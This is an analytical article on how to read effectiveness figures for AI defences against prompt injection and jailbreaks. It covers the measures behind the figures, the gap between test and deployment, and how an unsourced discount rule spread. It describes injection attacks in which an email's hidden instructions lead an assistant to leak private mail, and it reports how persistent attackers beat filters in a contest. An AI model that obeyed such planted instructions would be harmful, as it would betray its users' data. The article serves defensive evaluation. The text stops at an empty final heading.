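# Should the reported effectiveness of AI defences be discounted for deployment?

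## What does it mean to call a defence 85 percent effective?

A defence is any measure meant to stop attacks on an AI system, such as a filter that screens incoming text, training that makes a model harder to mislead, prompt instructions about what to ignore, or a limit on what the system may do. Vendors and researchers usually report a defence's effectiveness as a percentage measured in a test. An organisation that deploys the defence needs a planning figure, the level of protection it assumes when deciding what to deploy and which other safeguards it needs. How far the planning figure should be below the reported one depends first on what the testers counted.

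### Attacks and defences

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to work on as a single sequence of text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content the system reads, so that the system acts against its user or operator.

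Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and send messages. An attacker who knows only the person's address can send an email containing an instruction to forward private information. When the user next asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the instruction along with everything else and may carry it out. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers of such instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is instead the user, who tries to make the model produce what its developer has forbidden.

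Suppose the operator of the email assistant adds a guardrail, a separate model or filter that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. This guardrail scores each incoming email for how likely it is to be an attack, and the system blocks any email that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail. Other guardrails screen actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one that uses a classifier to check every tool call a coding agent attempts, such as running a command.

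Other defences do not use a filter. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, marks outside text, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Permissions can block the assistant's access to sensitive files, and a confirmation step can require the user to approve an action. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if a design choice guarantees that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Preventing an assistant from loading outside images is deterministic, because it stops data from leaking through them whatever the model does. Effectiveness percentages mostly describe probabilistic defences.

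### Three readings of one number

In its plainest sense, "85 percent effective" means that the filter blocks 85 of every 100 attacks. This is its detection rate, also called recall, and the remaining 15 percent is its miss rate. Both rates cover only attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a defence wrongly blocks.

"85 percent" can also mean that the filter correctly classified 85 percent of a test set containing both attacks and harmless emails. The table gives invented counts for two filters tested on the same 1,000 emails, 100 of which are attacks.

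| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 85 | 40 |
| Attacks missed | 15 | 60 |
| Harmless emails blocked | 18 | 90 |
| Harmless emails delivered | 882 | 810 |
| Detection rate | 85% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 10% |
| Classified correctly | 96.7% | 85% |

A vendor could call either filter 85 percent effective, although B lets through four times as many attacks as A. A filter that blocked nothing would classify 90 percent of this set correctly.

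Missed attacks and false alarms both have recognisable causes in email. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 44 percent of one sample of a detector's errors were missed attacks, especially ones that looked like ordinary meeting confirmations. In a sample of false alarms from a separate set of harmless texts, 30 percent were technical instructions and 26 percent were discussions of security or platforms.

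"85 percent effective" can also mean an 85 percent cut in the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. For the email assistant, an attack succeeds when private information leaves the mailbox. Many attacks fail even without a filter, because the model ignores the hidden instruction or carries it out incorrectly. If 30 percent of attacks work on the unprotected assistant and 4.5 percent work on the protected one, the relative reduction is (30 − 4.5) / 30, or 85 percent. The absolute reduction is 25.5 percentage points, and a vendor could also truthfully advertise that 95.5 percent of attacks on the protected assistant fail.

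A filter that detects 85 percent of attacks cuts the attack success rate by 85 percent only if it catches working attacks as often as attacks that would fail anyway. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks would work without the filter, and 15 of the 100 get past it. If all 15 are working attacks, the success rate falls from 30 to 15 percent, a cut of one half. If all 15 would fail anyway, it falls to zero. In this example, an 85 percent detection rate could therefore mean a cut of anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

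Published tests differ in which of these they measure. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the filter classifies it as harmless. By design, it does not measure whether the model behind the filter then does any harm. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the model also produces the harmful content. It reports the miss rate separately, as the "pass guardrail rate".

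A public contest shows how much the readings can differ in practice. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) invited people to attack a simulated email assistant much like the one above. To win, an attacker's email had to reach the assistant, escape detection and make the assistant call its send-email tool with the right recipient and content. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them and the defences flagged 183,000. The organisers also recorded what the model would have done with the flagged emails. Of these, 21,400 would have produced exactly the call the attacker wanted, compared with 3,000 of the unflagged ones that did.

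The defences flagged about half of the attacks that reached the assistant. They stopped about 88 percent of the attacks that would have worked, and more than 99 percent of all submissions failed. The first two figures differ because attacks that worked on the model were easier to detect. Of the flagged emails, 19 percent triggered the tool, compared with 4 percent of the others. The counts pool several defences, including spotlighting, which is not a detector, so they describe the whole contest rather than any single product.

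### What a test holds fixed

Even a clearly defined rate depends on the conditions of its test, including the set of attacks. A static test uses a fixed set written without regard to the defence, while a real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, revised in response to the particular defence. The choice of attacks matters even when none are adapted to the defence. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5 percent on earlier benchmarks, but the rate was 32 percent when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on it. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data on which a defence was built or tested and the data it meets in use.

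A detection rate also describes only one email, and an attacker can send many. If each had an independent 15 percent chance of getting past the filter, ten emails would get at least one through about 80 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one email tends to stop its near copies, and attackers learn from failure. In the contest, under 1 percent of submissions succeeded, yet in one of its harder settings 60 percent of the teams that took on a text classifier eventually beat it. Across all settings, teams that beat the classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that beat a language model prompted to judge incoming mail needed 506.

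A test also measures a defence within one particular system. The contest's attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-4o and about 23 percent of the time on GPT-5 with high reasoning, so swapping the model behind a filter changes the attack success rate even if the filter stays the same. The result also depends on the form of the input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) scores each injected instruction inside its host document, on the grounds that scoring the instruction alone does not measure the detection of indirect injection.

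The share of harmless traffic is the condition that test sets distort most visibly. In the table above, one email in ten is an attack, and 85 of filter A's 103 alarms are real. If the same filter screens 100,000 emails of which one in 1,000 is an attack, it blocks 85 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only 4 percent of its alarms are then real, although its detection rate and false-positive rate have not changed. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for a detector they had trained. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, falls from 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack to 0.070 with 999.

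A security team that gets more than twenty false alarms for every real one will probably raise the threshold, and then the detection rate from the test no longer applies. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It sets the threshold on the same harmless data it uses for the evaluation. This favours the detectors, as the paper points out, because a deployed system needs its threshold set in advance.

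### The unknown denominator

The operator can't calculate the detection rate from production logs alone, because they show how many attacks the filter caught but not how many it missed. Suppose that in its first month the filter flags 200 emails and staff confirm that 85 of them are attacks. The log would be the same whether another 15 attacks got through, for a detection rate of 85 percent, or another 300 did, for a rate of 22 percent.

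An operator can count a missed attack only if someone notices the damage, and a quietly forwarded message leaves little to notice. *Confidently Wrong* focuses on the worst case, in which the detector gives a real attack a low score and the rest of the system treats that score as evidence of safety. Staff who review only borderline emails will never open that one. An operator can estimate the number of missed attacks by planting test attacks or reading a sample of delivered mail, but can't get it from the log alone.

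Surveys of attacks in the wild have the same gap. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known injection phrases and then validated the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million addresses, and many of these came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers off their content. Validation removes false positives but cannot find injections whose wording was not on the list, so the count is a minimum. Google notes that attackers have many channels for prompt injection and that the public web is particularly easy to observe. Researchers cannot crawl private mailboxes in the same way.

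### Is partial protection worth having?

Some security practitioners think that a defence that is 85 percent effective does not work, even if the figure is accurate. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued that a solution that works 99 percent of the time is no good in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent and find it. He made a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately so that the database never treats it as a command. Willison (2025) adds that when a programmer applies this remedy wrongly, correcting the mistake restores full protection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison discusses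 products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks and says that in web application security 95 percent is "very much a failing grade".

Language models may be unable to meet the standard this comparison sets. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. The model has no internal boundary between commands and data for a defence to enforce, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

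Google and Microsoft build on much the same premise. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google adds five further layers to a specially trained model, including content classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and user confirmation for risky actions, to make attacks harder and more expensive. Microsoft says that its approach does not rely on blocking every injection, and it designs its systems so that a successful one should not harm customers.

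The contest data give the layered approach some support. On attacks that had triggered the email tool, a text classifier detected 60.4 percent and a second detector, which reads the model's internal activity, detected 76.1 percent. Together they detected 89.0 percent, close to the 90.5 percent expected if their misses were unrelated. Adding the language-model judge brought the total to 99.7 percent. These figures come from replaying old attacks, however. In the live first phase, a sixth of the teams that tried one hard setting with all the defences stacked still got through. The organisers then strengthened the full stack for the second phase, and nobody beat it on GPT-4o-mini.

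Willison's position is less absolute than his slogan. In 2022 he allowed that 95 percent might be good enough for some applications. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant without extracting its secret, and he accepts that model training has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against any deployment where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, and David C and Microsoft give similar advice. On this view, the value of an 85 percent filter depends on what the assistant can do when an attack gets past it. If the assistant only drafts replies, a missed attack produces a strange draft for the user to delete, but it can cause a leak if the assistant sends mail unsupervised.

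This argument depends on the user who reads the draft, and the evidence suggests that such users are unreliable. Willison cites figures Anthropic published for its auto mode, from a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. Willison sees this as a good reason to prefer auto mode's classifier to constant requests for approval, but he also points out that it would have let 11 percent through.

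## What does the planning rule claim, and what is it based on?

One planning rule for organisations that accept partial protection is to reduce a defence's test score by 15 to 30 percent to estimate its effectiveness in production. Under this rule, a defence that scored 85 percent is expected to be only 60 to 70 percent effective. The rule is quick to apply, but its wording allows two different calculations.

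### Percent or percentage points

A cut of 15 to 30 percent can be relative, in which case the buyer multiplies 85 by between 0.85 and 0.70. It can also be in percentage points, in which case the buyer subtracts 15 to 30 from 85.

| | After the smallest cut | After the largest cut |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cut of 15 to 30 percent | 72.25% | 59.5% |
| Cut of 15 to 30 percentage points | 70% | 55% |
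| Range given in the rule | 70% | 60% |

The rule is best read as a relative cut with rounded results, because that reading comes closer to the rule's own range than subtraction does. A relative cut is off by about two points at the top and half a point at the bottom, while subtraction is exact at the top but five points off at the bottom. The difference between the two readings is larger for defences that start well below 85 percent.

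The rule also doesn't specify which kind of percentage it applies to. If 85 percent is a detection rate, the buyer should expect 30 to 40 missed attacks in every 100, at least double the 15 implied by the reported rate. If it is the share of all inputs that a filter classified correctly, the buyer can't work out the number of missed attacks from the rule. It is also unclear whether 60 to 70 percent is a forecast or a floor. Actual performance should fall below a forecast about half the time, but almost never below a floor. An organisation deciding whether to let an assistant send mail unsupervised needs the floor.

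Searches of the web and research preprints, in several wordings, have found no study that states or tests this rule. It may have started in a talk, a consultant's slides or a private report, which such searches would miss. But three similar figures circulate widely, and a reader could easily take them as support.

### Defensive AI and the loss of half its effectiveness

Delafosse writes in *Why AI Underperforms in Real SOCs* that defensive AI systems "routinely lose 45–50% of their effectiveness" when they move from controlled testing to a live security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The article describes no test that produced this number. It probably comes from a study of deepfake detectors, programs that classify a video, recording or image as genuine or AI-made.

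For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of the material came through TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media, and the full set spanned 88 websites and 52 languages. The researchers ran freely available detectors on it and compared the results with those reported in the detectors' original papers, which used other test sets.

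Chandra and colleagues measured the difference in AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They report that AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The table shows averages of the rounded scores they published for nine detectors, three for each medium. The last column shows what share of its advantage over guessing each group lost.

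| | AUC on original tests | AUC on 2024 material | Relative fall | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 89% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% | 97% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 92% |

For video, the published scores fall by 41 percent, not 50. More importantly, "lost half their effectiveness" greatly understates what happened to these detectors, because a detector whose AUC drops by half, from 1 to 0.5, does no better than random guessing.

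Seven of their nine detection rates fell in the new tests and two rose, but none fell by between 15 and 30 percent. One image detector caught 94 percent of fakes in its original tests and 29 percent in the new ones. Another's rate rose from 67 to 99.9 percent because it labelled nearly everything fake.

The study also provides little evidence about products that organisations buy. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models, and the best reached 78 percent accuracy on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. They did not run those models on older test sets, so the study does not measure a drop in accuracy for any of them. The audio figure may also be too high, because the researchers labelled some hard recordings fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

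There is good evidence that the gap is real. Later audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection services, both cited in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), also support this. The size of the gap is much less stable. When Chandra and colleagues trained the free detectors further on 60 percent of the new material and tested them on the rest, average AUC rose by 57.6 percent for video and 80.6 percent for audio, but by only 4.5 percent for images. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reworked a simple image detector and raised its accuracy on the collection from 63 percent to 81 percent.

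Even the 2024 material was a test set rather than live traffic. People tended to upload items they could not judge for themselves, so hard cases were probably overrepresented. A deepfake detector also protects people from forged media, not an AI system from attack. Like many guardrails, it is a classifier, so the study gives reason to worry about distribution shift in guardrails too, but it did not test any defence against prompt injection, jailbreaks or harmful agent actions.

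### The 37 percent gap

The second figure concerns AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Kili Technology's *Agentic AI Benchmarks Guide* reports a 37 percent gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real use, and attributes the figure to "aggregated enterprise deployment data". Two other numbers in the same passage, a fall from 60 to 25 percent over repeated runs and a fiftyfold variation in cost, also appear in Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), so it is probably the source of all three.

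Mehta tested six agents on 300 office tasks and proposed scoring them on cost, speed and reliability as well as accuracy. The tests involved no deployment. Mehta claims in the abstract that the new score predicts "production success", but compared it with 15 specialists' ratings of how ready the agents looked. In the paper's one security measurement, also made in the laboratory, prompt injections succeeded 8 percent of the time against the most resistant agent and 18 percent against another.

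Mehta credits the 37 percent to a 2024 report from Amazon Web Services but lists the wrong authors. The report with that title, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, is by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024). It compares a team of AI agents with a single agent that has all the team's tools, using thirty scenarios in each of three fields. One language model played the user, another simulated the tools, and a third judged whether each conversation had met its goals.

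| | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The planning rule's number almost certainly comes from Shu and colleagues, who describe their result as an "absolute regression of up to 37%" for the single agent. This is the largest of three differences and corresponds to 27 successes against 16 in thirty simulated software projects. Both conditions were tested in the laboratory, and neither included a defence.

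### Twenty points off for browser agents

The third figure is the closest in form to the planning rule, because it is offered as a rule for buyers. In *Agent Benchmarks vs Production*, Walker advises subtracting 20 points from the published scores of browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, so a buyer who sees 75 percent should plan for 55. The scores are task completion rates, so this figure is not about a defence either.

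Walker puts the leading benchmark scores at 66 to 87 percent and reliability in production at 45 to 55 percent, without naming a deployment or giving a sample. The gap between those ranges could be anywhere from 11 to 42 points. Walker divides it among five causes that add up to between 23 and 42 points, and says they overlap enough to reduce the total to about 20.

The largest of the five causes, at 10 to 15 points, is that companies run a cheaper model than the one in the benchmark. A company could avoid this part of the gap by paying for the benchmarked model, or it could look up or measure the cheaper model's own score. The other causes, such as websites that change or block automated visitors, are closer to what a discount is meant to cover. But the article gives no data for checking the size of each.

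Taking 20 points from 85 leaves 65, the middle of the planning rule's range, but no source connects the 20-point figure to the rule. The other figures give results below that range. A relative cut of 37 percent would reduce 85 to 54, and a cut of 45 to 50 percent would reduce it to between 43 and 47. If those cuts applied to defences, the planning rule would be too generous.

### How one result becomes a general rule

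The deepfake figure changed a little each time someone restated it. Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* (2025) reproduces AUC scores from the study, labels the column of differences "Accuracy Drop" and summarises them as a 45 to 50 percent fall in performance. Colman's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025), a World Economic Forum article, refers to accuracy drops of 45 to 50 percent in "state-of-the-art" detection systems without naming a study. Colman runs Reality Defender, one of the companies whose detectors Chandra and colleagues tested, and the company's site does cite their work by name.

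Both of those versions are still about deepfakes. Delafosse's article extends the claim to defensive AI in general and presents the loss as routine. It first appeared on CoreProse, a site that describes its business as AI content generation. PulseAugur's *AI SOCs face major performance gap in real-world security operations*, a summary that a language model wrote from a single source, calls a reduction of 45 to 50 percent typical. A reader who sees only these versions cannot tell that the number probably began with nine free detectors of forged media.

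The 37 percent figure came to seem more authoritative as it was repeated. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* credits it to "a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology", although Kili had only repeated it. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* presents it as the central finding of Mehta's study, based partly on production data from Amazon. AI Tech Connect's *The four numbers that should organise every enterprise agent RFP this quarter* cites a "research consensus" that includes Kili, and recommends the figure to companies writing requests for proposals. Manthan attributes a gap of 37 percentage points to "recent industry data". The original comparison was in percentage points, but it compared one agent with several.

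The five pages appear to share one source, and that source measured something other than the gap they describe. A buyer who found all five might reasonably think that five organisations had measured that gap. The repetition is hard to spot because the claim is plausible. Most people who have deployed an AI system have seen it do worse than in its demonstration, so they have little reason to check a number that agrees with their experience.

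### The case for a rough rule

That experience is also the best argument for having a rule. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, which draws on the company's work on finding passwords and keys left in code, points out that real inputs are often ambiguous and may lack important context. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that detecting 97 percent of attacks on a benchmark the vendor chose is a very different claim from detecting 97 percent in production, where attackers adapt. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from such doubts, but Meta SecAlign did far worse on the email contest's attacks than on earlier benchmarks, which supports Mindgard's point.

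Vendors also have an incentive to publish their best result, and a buyer who chooses the product with the highest score will tend to pick one that was lucky in its test. Some discount is therefore likely to be more accurate than none, even if nobody knows how large it should be.

Buyers often have no better guide than this rule. In Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, the security specialist Anton Chuvakin complains that a claim such as "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything without a baseline and conditions. Kili Technology reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has found no standardised methods for monitoring AI systems in production. A small company can't run its own attack campaign against every filter it considers, but it can apply the rule for free. If it expects 1,000 attacks a year, the vendor's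 85 percent figure implies 150 misses and the rule implies 300 to 400. The higher estimate may persuade the company to add a confirmation step before the assistant sends anything.

This is a good argument for caution, but it would support a rule of "assume half" equally well. The range of 15 to 30 percent looks like the result of measurement, which can do harm. If a filter that scored 85 percent stops only 20 percent of attacks in use, a company that plans on 60 percent will believe it has already allowed for the difference, and may be less likely to test the filter than a company that knows it has no idea how well the filter will work. Too large a discount can also do harm, by leading a company to reject a filter that would have worked or to pay for safeguards it did not need.

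### What would justify the numbers

To support the rule, researchers would need to measure many defences both in a test and in use, keeping each defence's version, threshold and definition of success the same in both. The measurement in use would also have to include the attacks that got through, which an operator's logs do not record. Chandra and colleagues came close to this design by running each detector on old and new material, but their new material was another test set.

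For each pair, researchers could divide the rate in use by the rate in the test. If the relative reading of the rule is right, most of these ratios should lie between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the rate in the test. If subtraction is right, the difference between the two rates should be roughly constant, and the ratios should be lower for weaker defences. Researchers could then apply the rule to defences that were not used to set it and count how often it held.

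The spread of the ratios would matter as much as their average. Twenty defences with ratios close to 0.78 would support the rule well. If the ratios ranged from 0.2 to 1, the average could be the same, but a buyer who relied on it would have little idea what to expect from any one defence.

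## Can one percentage reduction suit every defence?

Even without paired measurements of that kind, we can see a problem with the rule from arithmetic alone. A reduction that looks moderate for a defence that scored 85 percent is enormous for one that scored 99 percent.

### One cut at several starting levels

Suppose the scores are detection rates. For a filter that detects 85 percent of attacks, the rule's range of 60 to 70 percent means 2 to 2.7 times as many missed attacks. If a filter detects 99 percent, a relative cut of 15 to 30 percent leaves between 69 and 84 percent, so it misses 16 to 31 attacks in 100 instead of 1. A filter that detects half of all attacks would miss 1.15 to 1.3 times as many as before. Under the rule, the best filters therefore have the largest proportional increase in missed attacks.

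This matters when an organisation compares products. In tests, a filter that detects 99 percent of attacks misses 80 percent fewer than one that detects 95 percent. Applying the rule's smallest cut to both detection rates means the filters miss about 16 and 19 attacks in 100, and applying its largest cut means they miss about 31 and 34. The better filter then misses only 8 to 18 percent fewer attacks than the other, so a buyer who trusted the rule would see little reason to pay extra for the better one.

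The rule also caps every defence at 85 percent, including one that never failed in its test. That is clearly too low for a deterministic defence, such as a block on loading outside images, unless someone configures it wrongly.

### Reducing the odds instead

The same drop can also be expressed in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A filter that detects 85 percent of attacks has odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 attacks detected for each one missed. At 70 percent the odds are 2.3, and at 60 percent they are 1.5. The fall from 85 to 70 divides the odds by 2.4, and the fall to 60 divides them by 3.8. Dividing a 99 percent filter's odds of 99 by the same amounts gives odds of 41 and 26, or detection rates of 97.6 and 96.3 percent. The filter would then miss between 2.4 and 3.7 attacks in 100, rather than between 16 and 31.

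| Score in the test | Relative cut of 15 to 30 percent | Cut of 15 to 30 points | Odds divided by 2.4 to 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0–42.5% | 20–35% | 20.9–29.2% |
| 70% | 49.0–59.5% | 40–55% | 38.2–49.0% |
| 85% | 59.5–72.3% | 55–70% | 60.0–70.0% |
| 95% | 66.5–80.8% | 65–80% | 83.4–88.7% |
| 99% | 69.3–84.2% | 69–84% | 96.3–97.6% |

The columns are roughly equal at 85 percent, the only level given in the rule. At other levels they differ because each is based on a different assumption about what goes wrong in use.

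A relative cut assumes that, in deployment, a filter misses a fixed share of the attacks it would have caught in the test. This could happen if 15 to 30 percent of real attacks arrived by a route the filter does not screen, such as inside images when it checks only text. A filter that caught 85 percent of attacks in the test and one that caught 99 percent would both miss all of these, so the same relative cut would be right for both.

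Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points assumes that every filter, however good, would miss the same number of additional attacks in every 100. This assumption fails for weak filters. Subtracting 15 to 30 points from a detection rate of 20 percent would leave between 5 percent and minus 10 percent, and a detection rate can't be negative.

Dividing the odds of detection assumes that attacks in deployment are harder to detect by a similar amount for every filter, and that a stronger filter has a larger margin. The result always stays between 0 and 100 percent. Multiplying the misses by 2 to 2.7 gives almost the same answer for a 99 percent filter, but it implies that a 50 percent filter would detect nothing.

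Odds also have a weakness, because they depend heavily on a few misses when the score is high. A filter that misses one attack in a test of 100 scores 99 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate reaches down to about 94.6 percent. The odds could therefore be about 17 to 1 rather than 99 to 1. If the filter misses none, the odds are infinite, and dividing them by a discount doesn't reduce them. A buyer should allow for the size of the test before applying any discount.

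### Old classifiers on new photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the form of such drops in computer vision in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that the field had used for almost a decade, by drawing new images from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. When they ran many existing classifiers on the new test sets, every classifier lost accuracy, but nearly all kept their rank.

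The table gives four of the accuracies they published and expresses each drop in three ways.

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Points lost | Relative cut | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 3% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a weak one | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 15% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, strongest | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 13% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, a weak one | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 31% | 1.7 |

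A single percentage reduction fits these results badly. On CIFAR-10 the reduction is five times as large for the weak classifier as for the strongest, and on ImageNet it varies by more than a factor of two. Subtracting a fixed number of points works well on ImageNet, where most scores are far from 100 percent, but fails on CIFAR-10. Dividing the odds by a constant is the most consistent of the three methods, although the divisor that fits still differs between the two datasets and rises somewhat with accuracy.

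Recht and colleagues got a better fit with the probit scale, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale, 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. Among the classifiers in their main table, the drop was nearly constant within each dataset, at 0.42 to 0.47 units on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 to 0.36 on ImageNet.

They offered a simple model of how this could arise, while warning that it should not be taken as the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill, *s*, and the difficulty of the images in a test follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is then

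(*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, *μ* rises and every classifier loses the same amount on this scale. If only the variation increases, *σ* rises and every score shrinks by the same proportion, so strong classifiers lose more.

The distinction makes a large difference to estimates for strong defences. Suppose attacks in use are harder on average, by just enough to lower an 85 percent filter's effectiveness to between 60 and 70 percent. Under the model, a 99 percent filter then falls to between 94 and 96.5 percent. But if attacks in use are only more varied, and the 85 percent filter falls to the same range, the 99 percent filter falls to between 72 and 88 percent. Real attacks might well be more varied than a test set, so the relative cut could be nearly right for strong filters even though its form is wrong for the photographs.

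### What the constant depended on

The near-constant drop on ImageNet depended on how the researchers chose the new images. Recht and colleagues asked online workers to pick out the images that showed a given category, and recorded what share of workers selected each image. They then built three test sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the set that most closely matched the original collection. It fell by 3.2 points on the set where at least 70 percent of workers had selected each image, and rose by 2.1 points on the set of the most frequently selected images.

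Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching procedure had introduced a statistical bias. Remeasuring the selection shares and correcting for this bias explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point discount. Even in this careful re-test, most of the discount came from how the researchers had picked the images.

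The researchers also considered whether developers had tuned their classifiers to the old test sets over the years. If so, later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old. But each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. This is evidence against growing overfitting, but the pattern would be the same if overfitting had affected every classifier by a similar amount.

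### Where the relation breaks down

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of distribution shift. On the probit scale, a straight line relating old accuracy to new accuracy explained more than 99 percent of the variation for several variants of CIFAR-10, and 98 percent for satellite images from later years. It explained 88 percent for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, counting only models pretrained on ImageNet.

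They also found cases where accuracy on familiar data was not a useful predictor of accuracy on new data. On images of tissue from breast cancer patients, models that were 95 percent accurate at familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent, no better than guessing, and 95 percent at a new one. A hospital could not have used any kind of fixed discount on the original score to identify which of those models would work.

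Later work found that a strong overall correlation between old and new accuracy can hide failures on parts of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the new data for groups of examples on which models with better old scores did worse. Across 71,433 chest X-rays, old and new accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. For a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60. It was also negative for about half of a set of online comments that the models had to classify as toxic or not.

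The researchers chose these subsets to produce a negative correlation, so they are not typical samples, and random subsets kept the positive relation. But the researchers used separate models to select the examples and to test them, which makes a fluke less likely, and the examples within each group often had something in common. In wildlife photographs, for example, the difficult images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones showed animals in daylight at the centre of the frame. A model that relies on daylight can become more accurate on familiar photographs and less accurate on those taken at night.

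Noisy labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of site was misleadingly linked to the region. When they also mislabelled many training images and the models memorised the wrong labels, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on new data. When they stopped training before the models had memorised everything, the two accuracies rose together again. In a simpler simulated setting, adding more noisy data reduced accuracy on new data.

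Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, when such reversals occur, choosing the model with the best score on familiar data can exclude the one that works best on new data. A discount that preserves the ranking cannot correct this mistake. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that the regular relation appears in many popular benchmarks because they leave out the changes that would do the most harm.

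For defences, the most important exception is a change in the data chosen by an adversary. Miller and colleagues' theory predicts a nearly straight-line relation between old and new accuracy only if the change is independent of the models being tested. In data with many dimensions, a change in a random direction rarely lines up with what a particular model relies on. An adversary who knows the model can choose a direction that does, and the relation can then become highly non-linear.

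The closest evidence on actual defences is more encouraging. *OODRobustBench* (2023) tested 706 image classifiers, all hardened against adversarial changes to their inputs, on 23 kinds of unfamiliar data and against 6 types of attack that their developers had not planned for. Robustness fell severely, but a classifier's robustness in the familiar setting still predicted its robustness in the unfamiliar ones in a roughly linear way. Both scores came from tests under attack, so the result gives less support to predictions from a static test.

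### Published trials and selective reporting

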